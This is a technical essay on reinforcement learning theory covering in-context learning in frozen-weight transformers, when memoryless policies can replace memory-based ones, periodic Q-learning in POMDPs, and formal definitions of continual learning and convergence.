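A recurrent neural network can keep learning after its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stop changing. Its internal activations carry over from step to step, so they can store information from earlier experience. In 2016, Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind and, separately, Yan Duan and colleagues at Berkeley and OpenAI trained such networks on many related tasks. Given a new task, the networks improved with experience while their weights stayed frozen. In 2020, Vladimir Mikulik and colleagues found that agents trained this way came close to Bayes-optimal behaviour on simple tasks. A Bayes-optimal agent earns the highest expected reward over all the tasks it might be facing, given what it has seen so far.

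More recent work on this effect, called in-context reinforcement learning, mostly uses transformers, the kind of network behind large language models. A transformer reprocesses its record of past actions and rewards, called the context, at each step. With frozen weights, it is almost exactly a fixed rule over histories, up to the length of context it can process.

The Decision-Pretrained Transformer is a network trained on many randomly drawn lever problems. Each training example pairs a record of pulls and rewards with the best lever for that problem, and the network learns to predict that lever from the record. After training, it starts a new problem with an empty record, samples each pull from its predictions, and adds the result to the record. In theory, a flexible enough network with unlimited training data should act as a posterior sampler. Thompson sampling, a well-known example, draws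 one possible version of the problem according to its probability given the evidence so far, then pulls the lever that would be best in that version.

In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether trained networks behave as posterior samplers. For levers that either give a reward or do not, a posterior sampler needs only the number of pulls and the total reward for each lever, so the order of the pulls should not matter. Chen and colleagues took records of pulls from 5,000 randomly drawn problems, sorted each record by reward and compared the network's action probabilities before and after. For other kinds of reward, they also replaced individual rewards while keeping each lever's total the same. The network's probabilities shifted systematically in all 56 tests (largest p-value about 0.0002), which covered three kinds of lever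 problem and records of 25 to 500 pulls.

A second test requires a network that predicts rewards as well as actions. If a posterior sampler simulates future pulls using its own predictions, its action probabilities after those pulls must on average equal its current ones, because data drawn from its own predictions can't shift its beliefs in a predictable direction. Two variants that predict rewards failed this test nearly everywhere. One of them still earned nearly the same reward as Thompson sampling on problems with normally distributed payoffs.

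P-values this small show that a difference exists, but it may be slight, since 5,000 samples are enough to detect a small difference. The results are consistent with the earlier finding about Bayes-optimal agents, because such an agent can fail the second test. It may be certain to pull left now but expect to sometimes pull right later.

The first test is relevant to the agent's memory. After 20 pulls on two levers that pay 1 or nothing, there are 1,771 possible combinations of win and failure counts, and Thompson sampling needs to distinguish only these. A network sensitive to order could distinguish up to 1.1 trillion records. Chen and colleagues rebuilt the network so that order could not affect it, and it still failed when they replaced the rewards. Its effective memory was therefore not the simple tally that the theory predicts.

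Other work examines what a fixed set of weights could compute in principle. *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (2026) considers temporal-difference learning, which moves value estimates towards the reward plus the next estimate, much as Q-learning does. It proves that a single simplified transformer layer, given a suitably arranged record, can carry out one such update on the whole record. The layer writes the new estimates into its output, reads them back and repeats the update, so k rounds of output perform k steps of learning. *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) gives a construction that uses the standard form of attention, the operation by which a transformer combines parts of its context. Its 15-layer network, with weights set by hand, estimates the value of a policy from a record, and the error falls as the record gets longer. A construction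 proves that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't prove that training will find them.

### Learning and remembering

The Q-learner stores its corrected estimates in a table, and the transformer with the repeated update stores its own in its context. The arithmetic is much the same, so it is hard to see why one should count as learning and the other as merely remembering. The difference in storage is not a reason to classify them differently, because the designer could have put the estimates in either place without changing any action.

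The distinction between learning and remembering seems to depend on which part of the agent state the analyst holds fixed. The analyst can split the state into two parts, θ and c. While θ is fixed, a single rule maps c to actions, and a change in c looks like remembering. A change in θ replaces that rule with another, so it looks like learning. If θ is the Q-learner's table and c is the current situation, every correction to the table is learning. If the table is instead part of c, the same correction is remembering, and the program is the rule that stays fixed.

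Training by the method of Kar and colleagues shows the same shift within one system. During an episode, only the agent state changes, while the parameters of the update function and the policy stay fixed. Between episodes, the algorithm adjusts those parameters. An observer of a single episode therefore sees an agent with a memory, but the whole training run can be described the same way by treating the parameters as more memory and the training algorithm as the fixed update rule. The claim "the agent did not learn during the test" is therefore incomplete without specifying what was supposed to stay fixed. For example, a transformer can behave very differently at pull 500 than at pull 1 without any change in its weights.

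In most current systems, weights and context differ however we label them. Context changes quickly, holds a limited record and disappears at the end of a session, while weights change slowly and last. These differences matter for some purposes.

A short test can miss slow learning. Suppose a Q-learner that considers only immediate reward assigns a value of 0.8 to the left lever and 0.4 to the right, and the left lever then stops giving rewards. Without exploration, the agent switches after 7 failures if its learning rate α is 0.1, but only after 69 if α is 0.01. A win-stay, lose-shift agent switches after one failure. In a test of 20 pulls, the Q-learner with α = 0.01 would look as if it had a fixed preference for left.

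Memory capacity matters when a run has more pulls than the memory can hold. A transformer that can read 500 pulls and drops the oldest to make room can no longer read the first pull when it chooses its 502nd. The first pull then affects its choices only through the later pulls it influenced. In a table of exact values, the effect of the first payoff shrinks but never reaches zero.

Whether memory persists matters when someone restarts or copies an agent. Suppose two agents behave identically for 100 pulls, one storing its estimates in weights and the other in context, and an operator then restarts both with an empty context. The first continues where it left off, while the second starts over. To describe the agents before and after the restart with one rule, an analyst has to include the restart as an event in the update function. The same care is needed with copies of one network, which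 share weights but not contexts, and with agents that keep notes in a file, which can outlast the session that produced them.

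## When a simpler policy can replace one that uses memory

If an agent can see the full state of a known environment, then for every policy with memory there is one without memory that earns the same reward on average, however large the memory. Replacing the policy this way simplifies many proofs, but it preserves only averages, and each replacement works for only one environment. When the environment is unknown or partly hidden, memory, randomness or keeping track of time can greatly increase the expected reward.

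### Occupancy measures

The substitution works because expected reward in an MDP depends only on how often the agent takes each action in each state. The occupancy measure counts these visits and gives later ones less weight:

μ(s, a) = E[Σₜ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)].

The sum starts at t = 0, and the term 1(…) equals 1 if the agent is in state s and takes action a at time t, and 0 otherwise. If r(s, a) is the expected reward for taking a in s, the expected discounted reward is the sum of μ(s, a) r(s, a) over all states and actions. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same expected discounted reward for any choice of r.

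Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, prove that every history-based policy in a discounted MDP has a stationary Markov policy with the same occupancy measure. Let μ(s) be the sum of μ(s, a) over all actions. The substitute takes action a in state s with probability

π̃(a|s) = μ(s, a) / μ(s),

which is the share of the (discounted) visits to s on which the original policy takes a. In states that the original never visits, the substitute can do anything.

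Laroche and colleagues write that they knew the finite case only from unpublished lecture notes, without a formal proof. But Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak had already replaced an optimal history-based policy with a stationary one in *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2019), using lemmas about occupancy measures that go back to 1988.

The proof tracks where visits come from. The agent is in state s′ either because it started there or because it took some action that led there, so

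μ(s′) = p₀(s′) + γ Σₛ Σₐ μ(s, a) p(s′|s, a),

where p₀(s′) is the probability of starting in s′ and p(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. This equation holds even for a policy with memory, because the next state in an MDP depends only on the present state and action. By the definition of the substitute, μ(s, a) = μ(s) π̃(a|s). Putting this into the equation gives

μ(s′) = p₀(s′) + γ Σₛ μ(s) Σₐ π̃(a|s) p(s′|s, a).

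The visits of an agent that follows π̃ satisfy this same equation. Substituting the equation into itself repeatedly shows that it has only one solution. Each substitution turns one more step of the right-hand side into visits by an agent following π̃ and multiplies the remainder by γ again. Since γ is below 1, the remainder shrinks to zero, leaving the occupancy measure of π̃. The two policies therefore visit every state equally often and take the same mix of actions there, so their occupancy measures are equal.

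Without discounting, the visits can add up to infinity, which leaves the ratio undefined. Laroche and colleagues show that there may then be no Markov policy that can replace the one that uses memory.

The smallest example has one state and two actions, "continue" and "stop". Suppose an agent always continues twice and then stops, and the discount γ is 0.9. Its discounted visits add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, of which 1.9 go to "continue". The substitute without memory therefore continues with probability 1.9/2.71, or about 0.70. It has the same discounted counts as the original, but it stops at its first action 30% of the time and occasionally continues for many steps. The substitute also changes with the discount, and if γ is 0.5, it continues with probability 0.86.

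### A coin in place of the lever-puller

When the payoff probabilities are known, the two levers form an MDP with a single state, because the machine never changes. In the long run, the win-stay, lose-shift learner pulls the left lever 75% of the time. A memoryless agent that pulls left with probability 0.75 therefore averages 0.7 per pull, the same as the learner.

Discounting slightly changes the bias of the matching coin, because early pulls count for more and the learner chooses its first lever at random. For γ = 0.9, the coin comes up left with probability 0.72.

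The coin matches the learner, but always choosing left earns a higher expected reward than either. Every MDP has an optimal policy that is Markov and deterministic, so memory can't raise the highest expected reward in a known MDP.

### What the coin does not reproduce

The learner's payoffs come in clusters. After a payoff, its next pull pays with probability 0.74, because the learner is probably on the good lever and stays there. After a failure, the probability is 0.6. For the coin, the probability is 0.7 in both cases. Over 100 pulls, both agents expect about 70 payoffs, but the standard deviation is about 4.6 for the coin and 5.3 for the learner, so they aren't equivalent for a designer who cares about variance.

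The same is true of limits that apply to whole runs. Suppose three failures in a row would do serious damage. Late in a run, the probability that any given three pulls in a row all fail is 0.027 for the coin and 0.036 for the learner, although both agents fail equally often overall.

Limits on expected totals do not cause this problem. Feinberg and colleagues consider an agent that must maximise one expected discounted total while keeping several others above fixed levels. These totals depend only on the occupancy measure, so under fairly general conditions a stationary Markov policy is good enough, but it may have to be random. If the agent may use the left lever for at most 60% of its pulls, the best policy pulls it with probability 0.6 and averages 0.64. The only deterministic stationary policy within the limit always pulls right and averages 0.4.

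Anyone who watches the pulls can soon tell the two agents apart. The learner never switches straight after a payoff, while the coin does so on 22.5% of its pulls. Laroche and colleagues prove that the substitute can produce any run the original can, so no run from the learner would rule out the coin. The difference in switching affects reward when an opponent or another part of the environment reacts to sequences of actions. Such an environment is no longer the one-state MDP in which the coin was a substitute for the learner.

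### Records of an agent that was learning

In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns from records of someone else's behaviour and cannot try actions itself. The theory usually assumes that a single Markov policy produced the records. Laroche and colleagues point out that this is often false. Several doctors may have treated the same patient, and common benchmarks contain data recorded while an agent was still learning.

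Their theorem repairs many of these proofs. A proof that uses only expected visits and rewards can use the Markov substitute in place of the policy that produced the data. The only change is in how to estimate the substitute. The usual estimate divides the number of times the data show action a in state s by the number of visits to s. For a policy with memory, each visit at step t needs the weight γᵗ, or the estimate will be biased. Methods that learn from whole sequences of actions gain less from the theorem, because the substitute produces different sequences.

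Some agents keep memory from one episode (a run that ends and starts again) to the next. Such an agent has no single occupancy measure, since it behaves differently in each episode. For a record of N episodes, Laroche and colleagues imagine an agent that picks one of the N policies used in it at random before each episode. That agent has a Markov substitute, which reproduces the average visits in the record.

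Suppose an agent always pulls left in its first 50 episodes and always pulls right in the next 50. The fixed policy that replaces it chooses left or right with equal probability. This policy gives the correct totals over the 100 episodes on average, but it describes neither half and would predict episode 101 poorly. The theorem allows an analyst to replace a learner's past data with data from a fixed policy, but it gives no reason to expect the learner to follow that policy in later episodes.

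### When the good lever is unknown

The coin that goes left with probability 0.75 matches the learner only if the left lever is the good one. If the right lever is good, the learner pulls left only 25% of the time, so no single coin can match it in both cases.

If the arrangements are equally likely, any coin averages a reward of 0.6, while the learner averages 0.7. A memoryless policy that varies with time does no better than a coin, because its expected reward at each step is also 0.6.

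This does not contradict the theorem, which is about policies that depend on the full state. The theorem applies here if the state includes which lever is good. The substitute policy then pulls the good lever with probability 0.75, but an agent can follow it only if it can see which lever is good. The learner gets the same result by remembering the last payoff instead.

One can also judge a policy by its score in its worst environment rather than by its average score. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for any finite set of environments with the same states, actions and observations. By this standard, "always left" scores 0.4 on the levers, the best memoryless policy (a fair coin flip) scores 0.6, and the learner scores 0.7.

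An unknown environment also makes good policies much harder to compute. For one known MDP and a fixed number of steps, the time needed to find the best policy grows polynomially with the size of the problem. When the environment could be any of several MDPs and policies may use the whole history, the problem is PSPACE-complete, and computer scientists believe that such problems have no polynomial-time solution.

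Finding the best policy can be hard even when the policy uses no memory. Bovy and colleagues prove that finding the best time-varying Markov policy for several MDPs is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The latter problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, a class that includes many well-known hard search problems.

### When different states look the same

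Memory can also help when the designer knows the environment perfectly. Suppose the left of two levers gives a reward only on odd steps and the right one only on even steps, and the agent observes nothing that distinguishes the steps. A stationary memoryless policy that pulls left with probability q chooses correctly on a share q of the odd steps and 1 − q of the even ones, so it gets half the rewards on average, whatever q is. A time-varying policy that alternates between the levers gets every reward, and so does a stationary policy with one bit of memory that flips at every step.

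These two solutions may be the same machine, because a time-varying policy needs a clock, and a clock inside the agent is part of the agent's state. Here the clock needs only one bit to distinguish odd steps from even ones.

If the two levers are equally likely to pay first, a clock is no longer enough, because any time-varying memoryless policy again averages 1/2. One bit of memory is still enough, but its update must use the payoffs. An agent that switches after a payoff and stays after a failure misses at most the first reward. The win-stay, lose-shift learner has the same amount of memory but the opposite update rule, and it earns at most one reward in total.

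Randomness helps in a different way, by keeping an agent without memory from repeating a mistake forever. For example, suppose two rooms look the same, but one has an exit on the left and the other has an exit on the right. The agent starts in either room with probability 1/2, and a wrong move leaves it where it was. Reaching the exit gives a reward of 1, multiplied by 0.9 for each failed attempt. An agent that always goes left gets out at once or never, so its expected reward is 0.5. An agent that chooses by tossing a coin at every step always gets out eventually, and its expected reward is 0.5/(1 − 0.45), or about 0.91. An agent that tries left and then right does better, with 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, but it needs either a clock or a memory of its first attempt.

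A well-known maze has the same structure. The agent sees only the squares next to its own, so different places can look alike. Baisero notes in the lecture slides *Partially Observable Control & Stateful Partially Observable RL (PORL)* that any deterministic memoryless policy fails from one of the two starting directions. A random memoryless policy succeeds from both but wastes steps, and a deterministic policy with memory can guarantee reaching the goal.

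The table gives the highest expected reward each kind of policy can achieve in the two invented tasks when the left lever is known to give the reward first.

| Kind of policy | Alternating levers (average) | Look-alike rooms (discounted) |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless, stationary, deterministic | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Memoryless, stationary, random | 0.5 | 0.91 |
| Memoryless, time-varying | 1 | 0.95 |
| One bit of memory, stationary | 1 | 0.95 |
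| Whole history | 1 | 0.95 |

### Ranking the kinds of policy

Sinha and Mahajan rank four kinds of policy for any agent state, with the state-update function held fixed. Stationary deterministic policies can do no better than stationary random ones, which can do no better than time-varying ones, which can do no better than policies that use the whole history. Each kind can also do strictly better than the one before it. In their example of a stationary random policy beating every stationary deterministic one, an agent with no useful observations does best by choosing one of its two actions with probability about 0.39.

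If a policy can use the whole history, making it random cannot raise the best achievable expected reward. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (2026) gives a short argument for this. Fixing the seed of a random policy's random numbers makes the policy deterministic. The random policy's expected reward is an average over seeds, so at least one seed gives a deterministic policy that does at least as well.

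Randomness is also unnecessary for an agent with limited memory if its policy may vary with time. The seed argument works here too, because fixing in advance the action for each agent state at each time step gives a deterministic time-varying policy. But fixing the draws of a stationary policy usually gives different actions in the same agent state at different times, so the result is no longer stationary. This is why, in the look-alike rooms, flipping a coin can do better than every deterministic stationary policy but worse than "left, then right". Sinha and Mahajan prove the result for time-varying policies by another route, and say that as far as they know it is new.

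The best policy of each kind earns the same reward when the agent state is an information state. This means that the agent state, together with the next action, predicts the expected reward and the next agent state as well as the whole history does. One example is the belief state, which lists the probability of each hidden state given the history. A window of recent observations generally doesn't meet these conditions, and neither does the internal state of a recurrent network. For most practical agents, then, the choice between these kinds of policy can affect the reward.

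### Learning a policy that repeats in a cycle

Standard Q-learning produces a stationary policy, which can't use the time step to choose actions. A policy with a separate rule for every time step has infinitely many rules to learn. As a compromise, Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2024), in *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs*, propose a policy that repeats every L steps and so has only L rules to learn.

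They illustrate the possible gain with a task on an endless row of numbered cells. In each cell, one of two actions is correct. The correct action earns a reward of 1 and moves the agent forward, while the wrong one earns −1 and sends the agent back to the first cell. The agent sees only whether its cell number is odd or even. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, an agent that always acts correctly earns 10, and the best stationary deterministic policy earns 4.02. Stationary policies that randomize their actions did hardly any better in a numerical search.

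The best policy of period 3 earns 7.48, and the best of period 9 earns 9.61. But a longer period isn't always better, and the best policy of period 4 earns only 6.18. A policy that repeats every three steps also repeats every six, so the best policy of period 6 must do at least as well as the best of period 3, but this doesn't apply to period 4 because 4 isn't a multiple of 3. No periodic policy earns 10, because the correct sequence of actions never starts to repeat.

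To learn such a policy, the agent keeps L tables of values and uses them in turn. After taking action a in agent state z at a step assigned to table ℓ, it receives reward R, moves to agent state z′ and updates one value:

Q^ℓ(z, a) ← Q^ℓ(z, a) + α[R + γ maxₐ′ Q^(ℓ+1)(z′, a′) − Q^ℓ(z, a)].

The only change from ordinary Q-learning is that the estimate of future reward comes from the next table in the cycle, with the first table following the last. While learning, the agent follows a fixed random policy called the behaviour policy. Sinha and colleagues prove that the tables converge if the behaviour policy keeps trying every action in every agent state and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

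The action values that learning converges to depend on the behaviour policy, unlike in an MDP whose state the agent can see. This is because one agent state can correspond to several hidden states, and the learned value of an action is an average over them, weighted by how often the behaviour policy reaches each one. Suppose two hidden states share an agent state. Left gives a reward of 1 in the first and 0 in the second, while right gives 0.6 in both. If the agent is in the first state 80% of the time under its behaviour policy, a learner that counts only immediate reward values left at 0.8 and prefers it. If the agent is there 20% of the time, the learner values left at 0.2 and prefers right. More data would not remove this difference, because each value is correct for the behaviour policy that produced it.

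Sinha and colleagues measured the effect in a task with six hidden states, two observations and two actions. They ran the algorithm with period 2 and with period 1, which is ordinary Q-learning, using three behaviour policies and 25 random seeds for each. One behaviour policy chose each action with probability 0.5. The other two favoured one action with probability 0.8, in opposite patterns. For period 2, these patterns also alternated between odd and even steps. The table gives the discounted reward of the learned policies.

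| Behaviour policy | Period 2 | Period 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven, first pattern | 6.793 | 0.0 |
| Fair coin | 1.064 | 1.064 |
| Uneven, opposite pattern | 0.532 | 2.633 |
| Best possible policy of that period | 6.793 | 2.633 |

The best periodic policy earns more than twice as much as the best stationary one. But the algorithm found it with only one of the three behaviour policies, and with another it did worse than ordinary Q-learning with a fair coin. The fair coin gives the same result in both columns because it behaves identically on odd and even steps, which makes the two tables converge to the same values. The authors say nobody yet knows how to choose a good periodic behaviour policy. Their proof also does not cover the common practice of changing the behaviour policy as the tables improve.

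They also argue that a clock is more than a substitute for extra memory. In their example, a sign at one end of a corridor shows whether the agent should turn up or down at the other end, and all squares in between look the same. An agent that stores a window of recent observations needs a window longer than the corridor. A policy of period 3 that uses only the current observation succeeds for corridors of any (even) length. The agent moves off at once if the sign points up and waits one step if it points down, then walks on a fixed schedule. It therefore reaches the junction at a different point in the cycle in each case, and can use the clock to choose its turn. The agent doesn't need to remember the sign, but it does need to count steps modulo 3.

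### Work since 2025

Ordinary Q-learning ends with a deterministic policy, because it always selects the action with the highest value. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2025), in *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs*, analyse a common variant that penalises the policy for being too predictable. They prove that it converges, typically to a random policy. This is an advantage for agents with limited memory, since random stationary policies can beat deterministic ones. One weakness is that the limit still depends on the behaviour policy, as it does in the periodic version.

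When the environment is known, a designer can compute a memoryless policy directly. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (van Zuijlen and Antunes, 2025) gives a method for this in tasks of fixed length, improving the rule for one time step at a time. Changing all the rules at once, which works in an MDP, could make the policy worse when states are hidden, because a new rule at one step changes which hidden states are likely at later steps, even when the observations look the same. The method never lowers the expected reward. Its most efficient schedule sweeps forwards and backwards through the steps and needs about half as many updates as repeated sweeps in one direction.

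The method may still stop at a policy that is not the best. Suppose an agent makes two moves and observes nothing in between. It earns 1 for "left, left", 2 for "right, right" and nothing otherwise. Starting from "left, left", changing either move alone lowers the reward to zero, so the method stops there. Finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard in general, so no fast method is likely to find the best one in every problem.

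Researchers disagree about how much randomness improves memoryless policies in practice. van Zuijlen and Antunes cite several studies in which random policies did better, but they also cite a 2023 study by Cohen and Parmentier whose results cast doubt on how general this is. In that study, memoryless policies came within 20% of the best possible reward on 60% of a large set of test problems. Some of the disagreement may come from comparing different kinds of policy, because randomness can help a stationary policy, but a deterministic policy is enough if it can vary with time.

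How useful memory is also depends on how quickly past observations become irrelevant. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a two-state environment in which the next state is completely random. Earlier observations then give no information about the current state, so the best estimate uses only the latest observation. Memory is more useful when hidden facts persist. The identity of the good lever is an extreme case because it never changes, so every past payoff remains evidence about it.

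## What it means for an agent to stop learning

An agent that remembers every payoff will eventually be almost certain which lever is better, and most people would then say that it has finished learning. But its rule for choosing a lever based on its history was fixed from the start, and its memory may keep changing after its choices have settled, so neither identifies what has stopped. A definition of stopping therefore has to compare the agent with something, such as a set of simpler agents or its own earlier states.

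### Learning as switching among simpler agents

In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues compare an agent with a set of other agents, which they call an agent basis. Any non-empty set will do. A learning rule σ selects one member of the basis after each history h, and that member sets the probabilities for the next action. The basis generates an agent λ in a given environment if some learning rule satisfies

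λ(h) = σ(h)(h)

for every history h that the agent and the environment can produce together. On the right-hand side, σ(h) is the selected member, which then reads the same history to choose its action. In a typical case, each member is a neural network with particular weights, and the learning rule is the training method that replaces one set of weights with another.

An agent reaches the basis if, after at least one possible history, it behaves like a single member of the basis from then on, whatever happens next. An agent is a continual learning agent relative to the basis if the basis generates it and it never reaches the basis.

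The basis containing "always left" and "always right" generates a win-stay, lose-shift learner that starts on the left lever. The learning rule keeps the same member after a payoff and switches to the other after a failure. (A random first pull would require a third member that chooses a lever at random, because these learning rules involve no chance.) The learner never reaches the basis, because whichever lever it is on may fail at the next pull and make it switch, so relative to this basis it never stops learning. If the left lever always paid, the same learner would stay there from the first pull and would count as having stopped learning at once.

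The definition can classify agents oddly because an agent counts as reaching the basis if it does so in just one possible history. Suppose we modify the learner so that it stays on the left forever if its first ten pulls all give a reward, which happens with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. The modified learner no longer counts as a continual learning agent, even though it keeps switching in the other 89% of runs.

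The agent must also match a member of the basis exactly. For example, an agent that ignores payoffs and pulls the right lever with probability 1/(t + 1) on pull t never exactly matches a coin with a fixed bias, because its probabilities change at every pull, though by less and less. Relative to the basis of all such coins, it never stops learning, even though it learns nothing in the ordinary sense. Abel and colleagues mention variants of the definition that would handle these cases differently, for example by requiring only that the agent come close to a member.

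### Problems whose best agents never stop

Abel and colleagues use these terms to define continual reinforcement learning. A reinforcement learning problem consists of an environment, a measure of performance and a set of available agents. Given a basis that generates those agents, the problem is continual if none of the best agents ever reaches the basis. No member of the basis can therefore be among the best agents.

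The original two levers do not pose such a problem, because the best agent for them is "always left", which belongs to the basis. Win-stay, lose-shift keeps learning even though it would do better to stop.

Now suppose the better lever changes sides with probability 0.001 before each pull. An agent that settles on either lever pulls the better one half the time in the long run and averages 0.6. Win-stay, lose-shift recovers from each change within a few pulls and still averages about 0.7. The best agents must do at least as well, so none of them can settle on one lever, and this is a continual reinforcement learning problem relative to the same basis.

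Abel and colleagues ran a larger experiment of this kind with ten small grid worlds that shared the same states and actions but differed in their walls and rewards. The active world changed with probability 0.001 per step, and the agent got no signal of the change. Over 250 runs, a Q-learner with a constant step size of 0.1 earned more on average than one whose step size shrank to zero. They call this conclusion unsurprising, but the shrinking step size that caused the second agent to do worse is part of the standard conditions that guarantee convergence in an unchanging MDP.

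### Whether learning is a matter of description

A different basis can reverse the verdict on the same agent. If win-stay, lose-shift is itself in the basis, the learning rule can select it after every history. The learner then matches a member from the first pull, and there is nothing to search for. One can turn almost any continual problem into an ordinary one in the same way, by adding its best agents to the basis. (The exception is a problem in which this would put every available agent in the basis.)

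An agent that never changes can just as easily be made to look like a learner. Abel and colleagues prove that, for any agent in any environment, infinitely many bases generate the agent without containing it. They number the possible histories and construct two new agents. One copies the original after even-numbered histories and acts differently after odd-numbered ones, while the other does the opposite. Switching between them reproduces the original. Similar constructions with three or more agents give infinitely many bases.

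For an agent that always pulls left, a simple basis of this kind contains the policy "left on odd pulls, right on even pulls" and its mirror image. The agent switches between these two policies at every pull, forever, so it is a continual learning agent relative to this basis, even though payoffs never affect it.

Abel and colleagues give two reasons why this does not make their definition vacuous. First, they conjecture that any definition of learning or convergence must depend on an arbitrarily chosen reference object. Second, they argue that designers can rarely choose the basis freely in practice, because the network they have the resources to build determines the basis, and only some training methods are efficient enough to serve as learning rules.

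This seems a good answer for designers. Once they have chosen a basis, there is a fact about whether the agent stops learning, although no program can determine it for every agent, environment and basis. The answer is less helpful for a transformer that learns in context with frozen weights. The transformer has stopped learning relative to the basis of weight settings, but relative to a basis of memoryless policies, it may keep switching between policies for as long as it runs. Both bases reflect real design choices, so practical constraints alone do not determine which one to use.

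A later measure does without a basis. Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, build on a 2025 proposal by Abel and others to measure plasticity, or how much an agent's observations influence its actions. Over a run of n steps, the plasticity of an agent λ in a set of environments E is

max Σᵢ I(O₁, …, Oᵢ; Aᵢ | A₁, …, Aᵢ₋₁),

where the maximum is over the environments in E and the sum over the steps from 1 to n. Each term is the information that the observations up to step i give about action Aᵢ, beyond what the earlier actions already reveal.

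If the original lever machine is the only environment, the plasticity of win-stay, lose-shift grows by about 0.78 bits per pull in the long run. Someone who knows the agent's earlier pulls but not the payoffs can't be sure whether it will switch levers. Plasticity is zero for "always left" and for the agent that pulls right with probability 1/(t + 1).

But a thermostat can also have high plasticity, because the temperature determines what it does. The measure therefore doesn't distinguish learning from reacting. It also depends on the choice of environments, which fits the conjecture that some arbitrary reference object is unavoidable.

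### When memory and performance settle

*On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* uses the agent's own memory as the reference. For an agent with finitely many states, Abel and colleagues measure how small a replacement could be from a given time on. The minimal size from time t is the smallest n such that, after every possible history of at least t steps, some agent with n states would behave identically from then on:

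c_t(λ, e) = min{n : for every h with |h| ≥ t, some n-state agent λₙ has λₙ(hh′) = λ(hh′) for every h′}.

Here e is the environment, |h| is the length of h, and hh′ is any possible history that begins with h. As t grows, the condition covers fewer histories, so c_t never rises. Because c_t is a whole number and at least 1, it must eventually stop falling. Its final value, c_∞, is the limiting size, and the agent's behaviour has converged once c_t equals c_∞.

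An agent that eventually pulls the levers with fixed probabilities has a limiting size of 1. In an MDP, an agent that eventually follows a fixed memoryless policy has a limiting size of at most the number of possible observations, because it needs to store only the latest observation.

On the original machine, win-stay, lose-shift has size 2 at every time because it always needs both of its memory states. By this measure, its behaviour has converged from the start, even though it never stops learning relative to "always left" and "always right". The two results are compatible because its actions keep changing while the amount of memory needed to produce them stays the same.

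The limiting distortion is about performance rather than behaviour. Let v(λ, e | h) be the agent's performance after history h, for example its expected discounted reward from then on. The distortion from time t is the largest difference in performance between two visits to the same agent state:

δ_t(λ, e) = sup |v(λ, e | h) − v(λ, e | hh′)|.

The supremum (the least upper bound) is taken over all possible histories h of at least t steps and non-empty continuations h′ that return the agent to the state it was in after h. Like the minimal size, δ_t never increases as t grows. Its limit, δ_∞, is the limiting distortion, and the agent's performance has converged once δ_t = δ_∞.

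For win-stay, lose-shift on the original machine, the distortion is always zero. With a discount of γ = 0.9, the agent's expected discounted reward is 7.12 when its bit is set to left and 6.63 when it is set to right. These values are the same at every pull, so the agent's performance changes only when its bit does.

An agent can have zero distortion and still be improving. Abel and colleagues prove that, in an MDP, every agent whose memory always includes the latest observation has zero distortion from the start. The Q-learner with a table, a counter and a seed meets this condition. Its reward may rise for thousands of steps, but its table and counter change as it learns, so the improvement never appears as a difference in performance between two visits to the same agent state. Zero distortion means that the agent state is enough to predict the agent's performance, whether or not that performance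 is good.

Distortion can stay above zero if the agent state leaves out something relevant. In one example, a Q-learner keeps a single set of action values for two situations, one with a reward of −1 and the other with a reward of 1. The agent can be in the same state in either situation, so its state doesn't determine the next reward.

In an MDP, an agent whose behaviour settles on a fixed memoryless policy also has a limiting distortion of zero. In general environments, behaviour and performance can settle at different times. Suppose an agent with one state always takes the same action, and its environment gives a reward of 0 for ten steps and 1 at every step after that. If performance means the next reward, the agent's size is 1 from the start, but its distortion stays at 1 until the rewards of 1 begin and then falls to zero.

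The opposite happens when an environment never gives any reward and an agent alternates between two actions for ten steps before settling on one. Its distortion is zero from the start, but its minimal size falls to 1 only once it has settled. Abel and colleagues give the earlier size as 2, which seems too low unless the observations reveal the time, because an agent with deterministic updates would also need states to count the ten steps. Correcting the number would not affect their conclusion.

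The table shows the three accounts applied to win-stay, lose-shift on three different machines, starting with the left lever each time. Performance here is the expected payoff of the next pull.

| Machine | Relative to "always left" and "always right" | Limiting size | Limiting distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left pays with probability 0.8, right with 0.4 | Never stops | 2 | 0 |
| The same, but the better lever changes sides with probability 0.001 | Never stops | 2 | Just under 0.4 |
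| Left always pays | Stops at once | 1 | 0 |

Only the distortion shows that the second machine changes. On that machine, when the bit is set to left, the next pull pays with probability close to 0.8 if the bit was set after fifty payoffs in a row on the left, but close to 0.4 if it was set after fifty payoffs on the right and then one failure.

### Judging an agent by the situations it meets

None of these measures shows whether an agent learns well. Researchers usually judge this by how close the agent comes to an optimal policy. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, reject that goal for continual learning. They argue that if a fixed optimal policy existed, finding it would end the learning, so the environments of interest should not have one. Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues (2025) draw the same contrast in a longer paper with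 the same title.

The argument can't apply to policies over whole histories, because under mild conditions every environment has an optimal policy of that kind. The argument is more plausible for the limited policies that Bowling and Elelimy consider, which map finitely many agent states to action probabilities. They note that their set of policies is essentially an agent basis, except that their learning rule σ may choose among the policies at random.

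They also reject the MDP as the standard model because it usually comes with the assumption that an agent can return to earlier states. They argue that in the real world, each history leaves the agent in a new environment that it can never revisit. They therefore propose judging an agent by how well it acts in the situations it actually encounters, a standard they call hindsight rationality and take from earlier work on games.

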